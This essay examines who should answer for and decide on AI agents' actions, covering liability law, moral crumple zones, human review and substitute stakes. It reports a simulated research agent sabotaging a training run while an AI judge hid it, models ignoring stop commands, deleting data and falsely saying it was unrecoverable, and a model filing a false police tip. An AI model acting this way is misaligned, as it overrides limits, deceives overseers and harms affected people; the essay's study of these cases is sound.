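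One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device accountable, and it seems to be enough that the law can hold their makers and users liable. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that liability has to take the form of controls in place before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions and an independent reviewer. A second AI model may not be independent enough to serve as that reviewer. In simulated experiments that Anthropic published in July 2026, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that shared its objection declined to report the sabotage.

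DeBardeleben is right that fining a firm does not deter the component that selects the action, because deterrence only works on something that expects to lose by acting. But a firm that fears a fine can still change what its agent does. A laboratory worried about scandal can train its agent on thousands of runs in which turning off a diagnostic counts as failure, or it can block the command. The agent then leaves the diagnostic on, although nothing has deterred it. DeBardeleben would reply that this pressure comes from the deployment, not from any stake the agent has. That is true, but a scientist who needs a reliable result has no reason to care where the pressure comes from if it works. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people is often weak too.

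### Masley's reply and the purposes of accountability

Masley thinks computers are easier to hold accountable than employees, and he illustrates this by imagining a company that treats its staff like software. When one of its drivers runs over a squirrel, the company reviews footage from the cameras that surround his car all day, operates on his brain to stop it happening again, and keeps him off the road in the meantime. Masley wrote this after a Waymo car ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals per mile as Waymo cars do, and many of these drivers leave before anyone can read their number plate.

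His argument depends on agents having nothing to lose. Rewriting a driving system at the first sign of trouble is acceptable only if it does not harm the system. If AI agents came to have interests, correcting them would need a justification, as punishing people does. The lack of stakes described in the first premise of the argument from stakes is meant to count against AI agents, but it also makes them easy to correct.

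If the purpose of accountability is to prevent the same harm from happening again, Masley has a strong case that easy correction is enough. But engineers can't always tell whether retraining has removed a fault or only made it rarer. One reader of his post observed that people could be more confident in a repair if they had written the system line by line and could point to the faulty instruction. Someone also has to insist on the repair when the owner would rather keep using the agent as it is, so even correction depends on an organisation that others can hold to account.

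Another purpose of punishment is deterrence. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's defense of punishment, which is that most people are rational enough for the threat of it to keep them in line. Threatening a driverless car's owner does not work on the car in this way. Masley can answer that the threat works on the company, which has its name on the car and loses money when the press reports an accident.

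Correcting an AI agent does not achieve retribution. That failure matters only if there is something good about making wrongdoers suffer, and even people who believe this have no reason to want revenge on a thing that feels nothing and did not understand what it was doing.

Masley's argument is weakest if accountability is meant to give reasons to those who were harmed. A patient who has needed surgery may want to know why it happened, and a promise that the next version will be safer does not tell them. Gogoshin reviews several accounts that treat blame as a kind of message. In one of these, the philosopher Miranda Fricker holds that blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, "a pained moral perception of the wrong one has done", so that both sides come to understand the wrong in the same way. An AI agent can write an apology, but there is little reason to think today's agents feel remorse.

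The hospital's director can do better, by explaining why the hospital chose the agent, what it knew about the agent's errors and why the nurse had so little time to check, and by apologising sincerely. Gogoshin also discusses Elinor Mason's argument that people can take responsibility for things they did not fully control, which suggests that the director could take responsibility even if nobody was at fault. Gogoshin concludes that AI agents do not threaten what is worth caring about in our practices of responsibility.

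The answerability reading is therefore right that someone other than today's AI agents has to answer for what they do. But this does not show that a person should make each decision, because the director can answer for the agent's doses without approving any of them. To give the patient a proper answer, the director needs to know what happened, have the power to change what the agent does, and care about the harm. A risk of bodily injury would not help with any of these.

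### Whether people want to punish AI systems

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) report that many people want to punish machines. They gave 3,315 US residents a story in which an AI program, a robot or a person caused harm in medicine or war, and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for AI programs and robots, compared with 2.41 for people. They wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54 on the same scale).

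Respondents did not expect punishing the machine to achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its power to deter the machine at −0.75 and its value as retribution at −0.89. Only reform scored above zero, at 0.55. They also opposed letting machines own property, which a machine would need in order to pay damages.

Lima and colleagues suggest that what people really want may be reform. Their data fit this poorly, since participants who thought a machine could be reformed were no more inclined to punish it than others (the correlation was −0.02). Those who thought punishment would deter it or serve as retribution were somewhat more inclined to (0.34 and 0.28). Some participants may have wanted only to condemn what happened. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, argue that punishing an AI system could have value for victims by condemning what happened, even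 if it did nothing else.

Their review found very little research on what the public expects, and some of it suggests that people's behaviour differs from their considered opinions. When participants in a 2004 experiment discovered that a computer had split a sum of money unfairly, they gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. After a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

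These findings support Danaher's claim that people will want to punish robots, though many survey participants did not want the machine punished. The findings do not show that any machine deserves punishment. Blaming the machine did not stop participants from also wanting to punish the people and companies behind it, such as the manufacturer. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law punishes a developer when victims want the AI system punished. Lima and colleagues did not test whether punishing the manufacturer would make people less eager to punish the machine.

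## Who pays under current law when an agent causes harm

No court can fine or imprison machines today, although many people want to punish them. Anyone who seeks compensation for harm done by an AI system must claim it from a person or an organisation. The argument's second premise is that some human beings bear bodily or legal consequences. How far this holds in law depends on who these people and organisations are and what they stand to lose.

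### How a claim reaches someone who can pay

Under agency law, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a nurse carelessly approves a dangerous dose, the patient can recover damages from the hospital without showing that the hospital did anything wrong. This rule does not fit AI agents. Deborah DeMott, a Duke University law professor quoted by the advocacy group Better Markets, holds that an AI system "lacks capacity to be an 'agent'" at common law. It cannot owe anyone a duty, so the law treats it as a tool.

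In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes. If using software removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace their staff even where the software was worse.

The distinction matters most when no person has been careless. Suppose the hospital lets its agent send routine orders without a nurse's approval. If a staff doctor had carelessly ordered the same wrong dose, the hospital would have to pay. Since the agent ordered it, the patient has to rely on negligence or product liability. A negligence claim requires proof that the harm was foreseeable and that the hospital failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by giving the agent more freedom than its error record justified. A product liability claim is usually against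 the maker and requires a defect. An agent that gets one dose in ten thousand wrong may not be defective, and a hospital that uses it may not be negligent. The patient could then be worse off than if a person had made the mistake.

Better Markets expects courts to close this gap by moving toward strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault. It also points out that when several firms helped cause a harm, existing law often lets courts hold each one liable for the whole loss, so the victim doesn't have to work out how much the developer, the hospital and a data supplier each contributed.

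### An airline, a search engine and two lawyers

The best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot that gave bad advice, not an agent that took actions. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the actual policy, on another page of the airline's website, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for a return trip, and the airline refused a refund. Moffatt bore the loss for fifteen months, until British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in a small-claims decision, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

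In the case over its chatbot, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", which would have excused it for its human staff as well. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a description that Schneier and Better Markets both report as the airline's own claim. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website. It ruled that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but hardly discussed what a careful airline would have done differently, so the standard it applied was close to strict liability. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it is a small-claims decision.

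On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google over AI summaries that described two Munich publishers as involved in scams and subscription traps. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection. German courts had previously treated search engines as indirect infringers, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court held Google directly liable because the summaries contained new statements instead of listing other people's.

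The court also reasoned that the publishers would have had no effective remedy if Google were liable only for obvious violations, because the linked websites had never made the false claims. It described an AI system's opinion as "the result of an algorithm" rather than anyone's conviction, and so as mainly a product of Google's business. Google was therefore responsible for the summaries, even though nobody had meant the claims in them.

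In this case strangers read the output and the publishers' reputations suffered. The publishers won an interim injunction that stops Google from repeating most of the claims but does not compensate them for the damage. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Google must cover 80 per cent of the legal costs and the publishers 10 per cent each. The ruling was not final, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter in a similar case from Hamm.

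Courts have penalized lawyers for filing citations invented by AI systems. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim. ChatGPT invented several precedents, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. A federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named as authors of the invented opinions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paid nothing. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama went beyond fines, removing three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referring them to the state bar.

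The lawyers had a professional duty to check what they filed, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer like Moffatt should compare one part of an airline's website with another. The Munich court likewise rejected Google's argument that readers could check the sources themselves. A hospital that relies on an agent is probably closer to the lawyers than to Moffatt, because patients expect it to check their treatment.

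### Statutes in December 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts presents the statute as following from the IBM slogan, with accountability passing to the people and organisations behind the computer.

AB 316 changes less than it may seem to. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had ever won with the autonomy defence. Victims must still prove every element of their claim. Business groups had objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system, and the final text expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. A hospital in California therefore can't use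 the defence that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the dose. That argument is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Makers cannot avoid this liability by contract. They can defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law removes that defence.

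The directive would help a patient who bleeds after a wrong dose, but it would not have helped Moffatt or the Munich publishers. It covers only individuals' claims for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it excludes purely financial losses like Moffatt's and any claim by a company.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that someone's careless use of AI caused a harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. An injured patient in the EU will therefore have common rules for suing the agent's maker, but a claim that the hospital used the agent carelessly will depend on national law.

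Some American states have ruled out making an AI system the defendant. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and Utah did so in 2024. In Ohio, legislators proposed in 2025 to declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property and make their owners or developers responsible for the harm they cause. These measures change little for existing claims, because no US court treats an AI system as a person, but they would hinder proposals to give agents legal personality.

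### Losses that stay with victims

A right to compensation is worth little to someone who never claims it. Moffatt spent over a year pursuing C$650.88 without a lawyer, and many customers would have given up. Families suing the American insurer UnitedHealth allege that it used an AI model with a 90 per cent error rate to deny care to elderly patients, counting on few of them to appeal. The figure comes from denials that patients appealed, which were probably the least justified, so the true error rate may be much lower. A court has let the case proceed. If the allegation is true, the patients who did not appeal bore the cost of the model's mistakes and the company saved money.

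Contracts can also make the user bear a loss. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. Air Canada could not rely on its own terms because it never showed them to the tribunal, so the decision leaves open whether an airline that did so could succeed. Such terms bind only those who accept them. The Munich publishers had not accepted any, and a patient will not have signed the contract between the hospital and the agent's developer. If that contract caps the developer's liability, the hospital may have to pay the patient in full and recover only a little of the money from the developer.

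Other victims can't find anyone to sue. In the *How to Count AIs* story about a hacked home network, investigators cannot tell who was instructing the agent that authorised the intrusion. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it under a false name, and a statute like AB 316 does not help a victim who cannot identify the defendant.

Some firms are too poor to pay for the harm they might do. A start-up with $1 million in assets might deploy an agent that could cause $20 million of damage. Suppose a $50,000 safety check lowers the chance of this by one percentage point, which reduces the expected damage by $200,000. The check is worth doing, but the start-up can lose no more than its $1 million, so the check reduces its own expected loss by only $10,000. It therefore has a financial reason to skip the check. If the damage happens, the victims bear up to $19 million of it. Shareholders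 may lose only what they invested if the firm goes bankrupt, because limited liability normally protects their own money.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

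Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so detectives spent no time on it. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police about nine days later, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

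Anthropic answered for the tip by explaining what the model had done, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations and saying it was changing its training. But it faced little beyond criticism and the cost of these measures, and neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune mentions a fine, a charge or a lawsuit. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, so the company answered for it only because it had chosen to look for such cases and disclose them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

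A federal investigation could cost Anthropic more. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The inquiry began in the summer, before Anthropic had discovered the tip, so the tip can't have prompted it. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, and the company would bear both.

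A person who sent the same tip might have gone to jail. In Pennsylvania, pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing you have none is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. The offence requires knowledge, and no one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. A company can pay damages for something its software did, but a prison sentence generally requires a person who did wrong with a guilty mind. When an agent takes over a task from a person, an organisation therefore tends to bear the financial consequences of a mistake, while the threat of prison often disappears.

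In law, then, the second premise is true mostly of organisations and their money. The exceptions involve people who misuse an AI system or fail to supervise it. In 2025 the High Court in England warned lawyers that deliberately giving a court false citations could amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. After the self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, who was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

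## Whether those who bear the consequences should decide

After the Uber crash, the safety driver was the only person to receive a criminal sentence, although Uber had built the software and designed the driver's job. The argument's fifth premise, that those who bear the consequences should decide, seems to offer a remedy, since it would give real power over a machine to whoever must answer for its mistakes. But there are at least three reasons for giving authority to those who bear the consequences, and in the hospital case they support giving it to different people.

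### Incentives, fairness and self-determination

The *incentive ground* is that people who will suffer from a bad decision have more reason to make a good one. This favours the patient, since nobody loses more from a bleed. But most patients can't tell a good dose from a bad one, and the students in Nairobi barely improved on hard questions even with a month's income at stake. The hospital has less to lose, but it can test the agent, hire a pharmacist or give each nurse fewer orders to approve. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, so that the people able to prevent harm would have a stake in doing so. The fifth premise instead gives authority to people who already have a stake.

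The nurse's incentive may also be weaker than it looks. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that people who use AI feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions. If so, a nurse might check an agent's dose calculation less carefully than their own, even though their licence is equally at risk.

The *fairness ground* is that it is wrong to blame people for decisions they could not influence. This supports giving the nurse more control, since the nurse may lose a job over the agent's dose. But the hospital could also remove the unfairness by holding the director responsible for the agent's doses instead of the nurse. Fairness therefore requires that blame and control go together, but it doesn't settle who should have them.

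The *self-determination ground* is that people have a right to decide what happens to them, even if someone else would decide better. In a 1914 case about surgery without consent, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". This is the only ground that treats the body as special, and it favours the patient over the nurse.

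A patient's right to decide does not favour human judgment over an AI agent's. The patient can refuse a dose whether a doctor or an agent proposed it. A patient who learns that the agent makes half as many errors as the staff could also ask to rely on the agent, and the hospital could hardly use the patient's right to decide to justify insisting on a doctor's judgment.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argued that people should have power over a decision in proportion to what they have at stake in it. An older example from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) counts against this. Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The choice would be hers even if she hardly minded either way and a refusal would ruin one suitor's life, so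 a defender of the principle can't explain her authority by saying that she has the most at stake. The suitors' stakes entitle them to consideration, but not to a share in the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name *moral crumple zone* to cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that is very close to the hospital case, a chatbot recommends drugs the patient should not take, and the nurse who failed to catch the mistake gets the blame.

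People in a moral crumple zone can still deserve some of the blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the Uber safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had done too little to keep the remaining driver attentive. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had made a lapse of attention likely and dangerous.

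Interviews with workers show how this can happen in less dramatic jobs. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, spoke to 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work. The six in healthcare were all physicians, and their systems flagged abnormalities or suggested diagnoses but left the final decision to them. The five in finance had less power, because software approved or refused loans and bank staff had to explain the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had missed this, but they had little means of giving it that information.

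Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, which is DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry seen from the worker's side. Their sample is small, and each arrangement appeared mostly in one industry, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the AI system's role from the effect of the job. Still, the interviews suggest that workers who answer for a decision don't always need the power to make it. The bank staff mainly wanted reasons they could pass on to customers, advice on what might change the result, and a way to report unusual circumstances.

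Observers may make the problem worse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI system share responsibility as teammates, observers shift it towards the person, even though earlier research had found that people readily blame algorithms for errors. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people see a human as more of a cause of harm than an AI system that acts the same way, though they also consider developers important causes.

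Advice to put a named person in charge can therefore backfire. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72 per cent of the 29 who responded agreed. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman warned of cases where "the model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged". Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance need not fail.

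The accompanying recommendations were to name an accountable human for every decision and to share responsibility among developers, deployers and those who define an agent's task. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than setting up a system of shared responsibility, so a company may only name someone, and choose the nearest employee.

Shared responsibility can diminish over the steps of a workflow, a problem that a framework in the journal *Digital Society* calls a "responsibility cascade". If one model summarises a patient's chart, a second proposes a dose and a third sends the order, the person overseeing each step can say they relied on the step before.

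### When an approval is a real decision

When an AI agent proposes a dose and a nurse approves it, the nurse makes a real decision only if they know enough to recognise a wrong dose, have time to look for one and can refuse it. Otherwise, the agent in effect decides.

The knowledge has to include something that does not come from the agent or the chart it read, such as a fresh reading of the patient's weight. But even experts who have independent evidence and are free to disagree often follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 46 per cent of the time and inexperienced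 ones 20 per cent.

If it takes a nurse five minutes to check an order properly, checking forty takes more than three hours of a shift. If one proposed dose in a thousand is dangerous, the nurse will see one about every 25 shifts, and errors that rare are hard to notice. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. So when an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Patients are still safer overall, but the improvement comes from the agent, and the nurse's approval adds less.

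Adding automated checks may not help the reviewer. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) discusses software companies whose agents write code faster than people can read it. It argues that more automation widens the gap between approving code and understanding it, because reviewers with little time check whether the tests passed instead of reading the code.

The power to refuse can also be weaker than it appears. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, a recruiting director could reject the AI system's recommendations but had to justify doing so to the team, while accepting them needed no defence. The director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Sometimes a refusal has no effect. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent sort her email. It began deleting messages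 in bulk and continued despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, until she shut down the process by hand.

A hospital could test whether nurses check an agent's orders before approving them by occasionally inserting a wrong dose and counting how many the nurses stop. It would need a safeguard to keep these orders from reaching the pharmacy. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If nurses stopped only one in five of the wrong doses, the hospital would know that it was relying mostly on the agent, whatever its policy on human control.

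### Approving acts, setting limits and owning outcomes

Approving each act is only one way for people to hold authority over an agent. It works best when acts are few, serious and hard to undo. In a long series of small acts, every approval can be reasonable and the result still bad. Huang imagines a record with "forty-seven green lights" and no information about where they lead. A doctor might approve a slightly higher dose every day for a week and end up doubling the original dose without having decided to.

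People can instead set limits in advance. The hospital's pharmacists could list the drugs the agent may order, cap the doses and exclude frail patients, then let the agent act within those limits. They could spend a week on these rules, while the nurse has seconds for each order. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent this way. But those people have to anticipate what could go wrong. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the false police tip ruled out several kinds of action, but not filling in forms.

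Limits also have to be enforced, because an agent can disregard instructions. Huang recounts how an entrepreneur using Replit's agent wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records, invented 4,000 fake users and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Software that denied the agent permission to delete records would have protected them better than a written instruction.

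A third arrangement makes someone the owner of the outcome. The hospital's director might answer for the rate of bleeds among all the patients whose doses the agent sets, and have the power to change the agent's limits or withdraw it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* recommends this kind of ownership for whole batches of work or whole systems, because nobody can understand every individual change. But a pattern becomes visible only after several patients have been hurt. The role can also become another moral crumple zone if the owner lacks the power to change anything. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service of coding agents make users responsible for the output no matter how much the agent did by itself. The paper proposes recording separately who started a task, approved the plan, carried out the change and put it into use.

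The three arrangements can be combined. Pharmacists could set limits for routine orders, doctors could approve doses for frail patients, and the director could be responsible for the results. People would then control the agent without approving most of its doses. An essay in Undark (2026) suggests keeping a record of who authorised an agent's scope, who could have prevented an act and who must answer for it. In this hospital, these might be three different people, none of them physically at risk.

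### Human authority without stakes

One reason to keep people in charge, whether or not they bear the consequences, is that nobody can yet verify that an AI system has good values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude generally not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude's own ethical judgment favors doing so, because training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. The company accepts that this has a drawback, since a model with good values may sometimes be right when its overseers are wrong.

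As long as people can't tell whether a model's values are good, they have reason to keep the power to correct it. They lose little by keeping that power if the values are good, because they will seldom need to use it, and it may prevent a disaster if the values are bad. A critic can reply that nobody can verify a doctor's values either, but hospitals have long experience of how doctors go wrong, and one doctor's hidden flaw does not appear in thousands of copies at once.

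This argument supports giving humans the power to stop and correct AI systems more than it supports requiring them to approve each action. It is also temporary, because better methods of checking a model's values would weaken it. Anthropic bases its authority over Claude on current laws and norms, which make the company responsible for training and overseeing the model, rather than on a claim to be wiser. This is close to the fifth premise, but society assigns the responsibility, and it does not depend on the company being hurt.

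Democratic legitimacy is a more lasting reason for humans to decide. When a parliament sets a speed limit, it binds people who disagree, but they have reason to accept the law because they had a vote, can campaign against it and can remove the legislators who passed it. An AI system might choose better speed limits, but citizens who could not remove it would lose something even if the roads became safer. Their claim to a say does not grow with their stakes, since a person who drives all day has the same single vote as a person who never leaves home. Legitimacy matters less for the dose of a blood thinner, and voters could legitimately decide to let AI agents set doses.

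### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, executives at AI companies argued publicly about how much authority to give *superintelligent* AI, systems far more capable than any person. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. They reason that once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over control to giving up driving once driverless cars are safer.

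Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

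Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender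 human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction fits some of those remarks better than others. Turning over safety-critical work can mean letting software drive, which is a task. His 2024 essay described one possible future in which AI systems distribute an economy's resources, and that is harder to call a task, even if the systems derive their choices from human values. His critics have a similar difficulty, because their companies also build agents that take over decisions, and a general commitment to human control doesn't settle which decisions people should keep. Small tasks can also add up to government. An agent that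 decides each claim at a welfare office is completing tasks, but over a year its decisions determine how the state treats the poor.

Both sides quoted by Axios and Newsweek appealed to self-determination, this time for whole societies. Nobody quoted argued that people should decide because AI can't be hurt. Self-determination is a good reason for citizens to keep authority over the rules they live under and over AI companies, but it does little to justify requiring a person to approve every dose.

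### If AI agents came to have stakes

Suppose engineers build an agent that has something to lose, perhaps because it can suffer. If stakes give people a claim to authority, they should give this agent one too. Someone who defended human control only by pointing to stakes would then have no reason to deny that claim.

How much the agent could claim a right to decide would depend on the reason for giving it a say. Self-determination might give it a say in its own retraining or deletion, but not in a patient's treatment. The argument from incentives supports a broader claim, since an agent that suffered whenever a patient bled would have as much reason as any nurse to choose carefully. Weighing claims by what each party has at stake would also cause a problem with agents that can copy themselves. If each of the eighteen Claudes in the story of the home network had its own life to lose, an operator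 could outweigh the householder just by running more copies.

A defender can answer that stakes are necessary for authority but not sufficient. A dog has the most at stake in its own surgery, and its interests count, but its owner decides because the dog cannot weigh the risks. This reply defeats an agent's claim to authority only if the agent lacks whatever else authority requires. If authority also requires the ability to understand and weigh reasons, a capable agent might have more of that ability than many people do. A defender who instead requires the decider to be human is no longer arguing from stakes.

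If AI agents could suffer, doubts about their values would remain, because a being that can suffer may still want the wrong things. Democratic legitimacy would be a less secure reason to exclude them from decisions. If they were moral patients living under laws that people made, they could ask for a say in those laws on much the same principle as people do.

The difficulty also arises for more modest proposals to give agents something to lose so that people can trust them with more decisions. Suppose the hospital's agent owned the deposit it forfeits when a patient is harmed, and losing it made the agent worse off. If a nurse overruled the agent's dose, the patient bled, and the hospital kept the deposit, the agent would have the same complaint as a nurse blamed for a dose the agent chose.

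## Money, insurance and legal personality as substitutes for a body

If the hospital's agent forfeits a deposit when a dose it chose harms a patient, that deposit is a substitute stake. According to the argument's fourth premise, no substitute stake gives an agent's decisions the value that human judgment gets from bearing consequences. Corporations are an obvious reason to doubt this. They have no bodies, but victims can sue them, courts can fine them and the state can dissolve them, and most people assume these threats make corporations behave better.

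Coffee (1981) questioned that assumption in *No Soul to Damn*. The title comes from a remark by Baron Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, that a corporation has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. Church courts tried excommunicating corporations until Pope Innocent IV forbade it in the thirteenth century because a corporation had no soul to lose. Modern courts use fines instead. Coffee asked whether a fine could be large enough to work, and whether it reached the people who had made the decision.

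### How large a penalty must be

A penalty (*F*) deters an act if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it (*p*) exceeds the gain from the act (*G*), or *pF* > *G*. If an AI agent could gain $1,000 by breaking a rule and had a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, it would need to stand to lose more than $5,000. With a $500 deposit, its expected loss would be only $100, and even if it were certain to be caught, it would still end up $500 ahead. If a court also took back the $1,000, that would count towards the $5,000, and the deposit would need to exceed $4,000.

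Better detection lowers the forfeit needed. If the agent had a 90 per cent chance of getting caught, a little over $1,111 would be enough. Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, points out that developers can log what a system perceived and decided, which makes its users easier to hold to account than people in an ordinary organisation. But someone needs a reason to read the logs. Coffee noted that victims of corporate crime often never learn of it, as when competitors secretly fix prices and customers overpay. An agent that slightly overcharges thousands of customers might escape notice in the same way.

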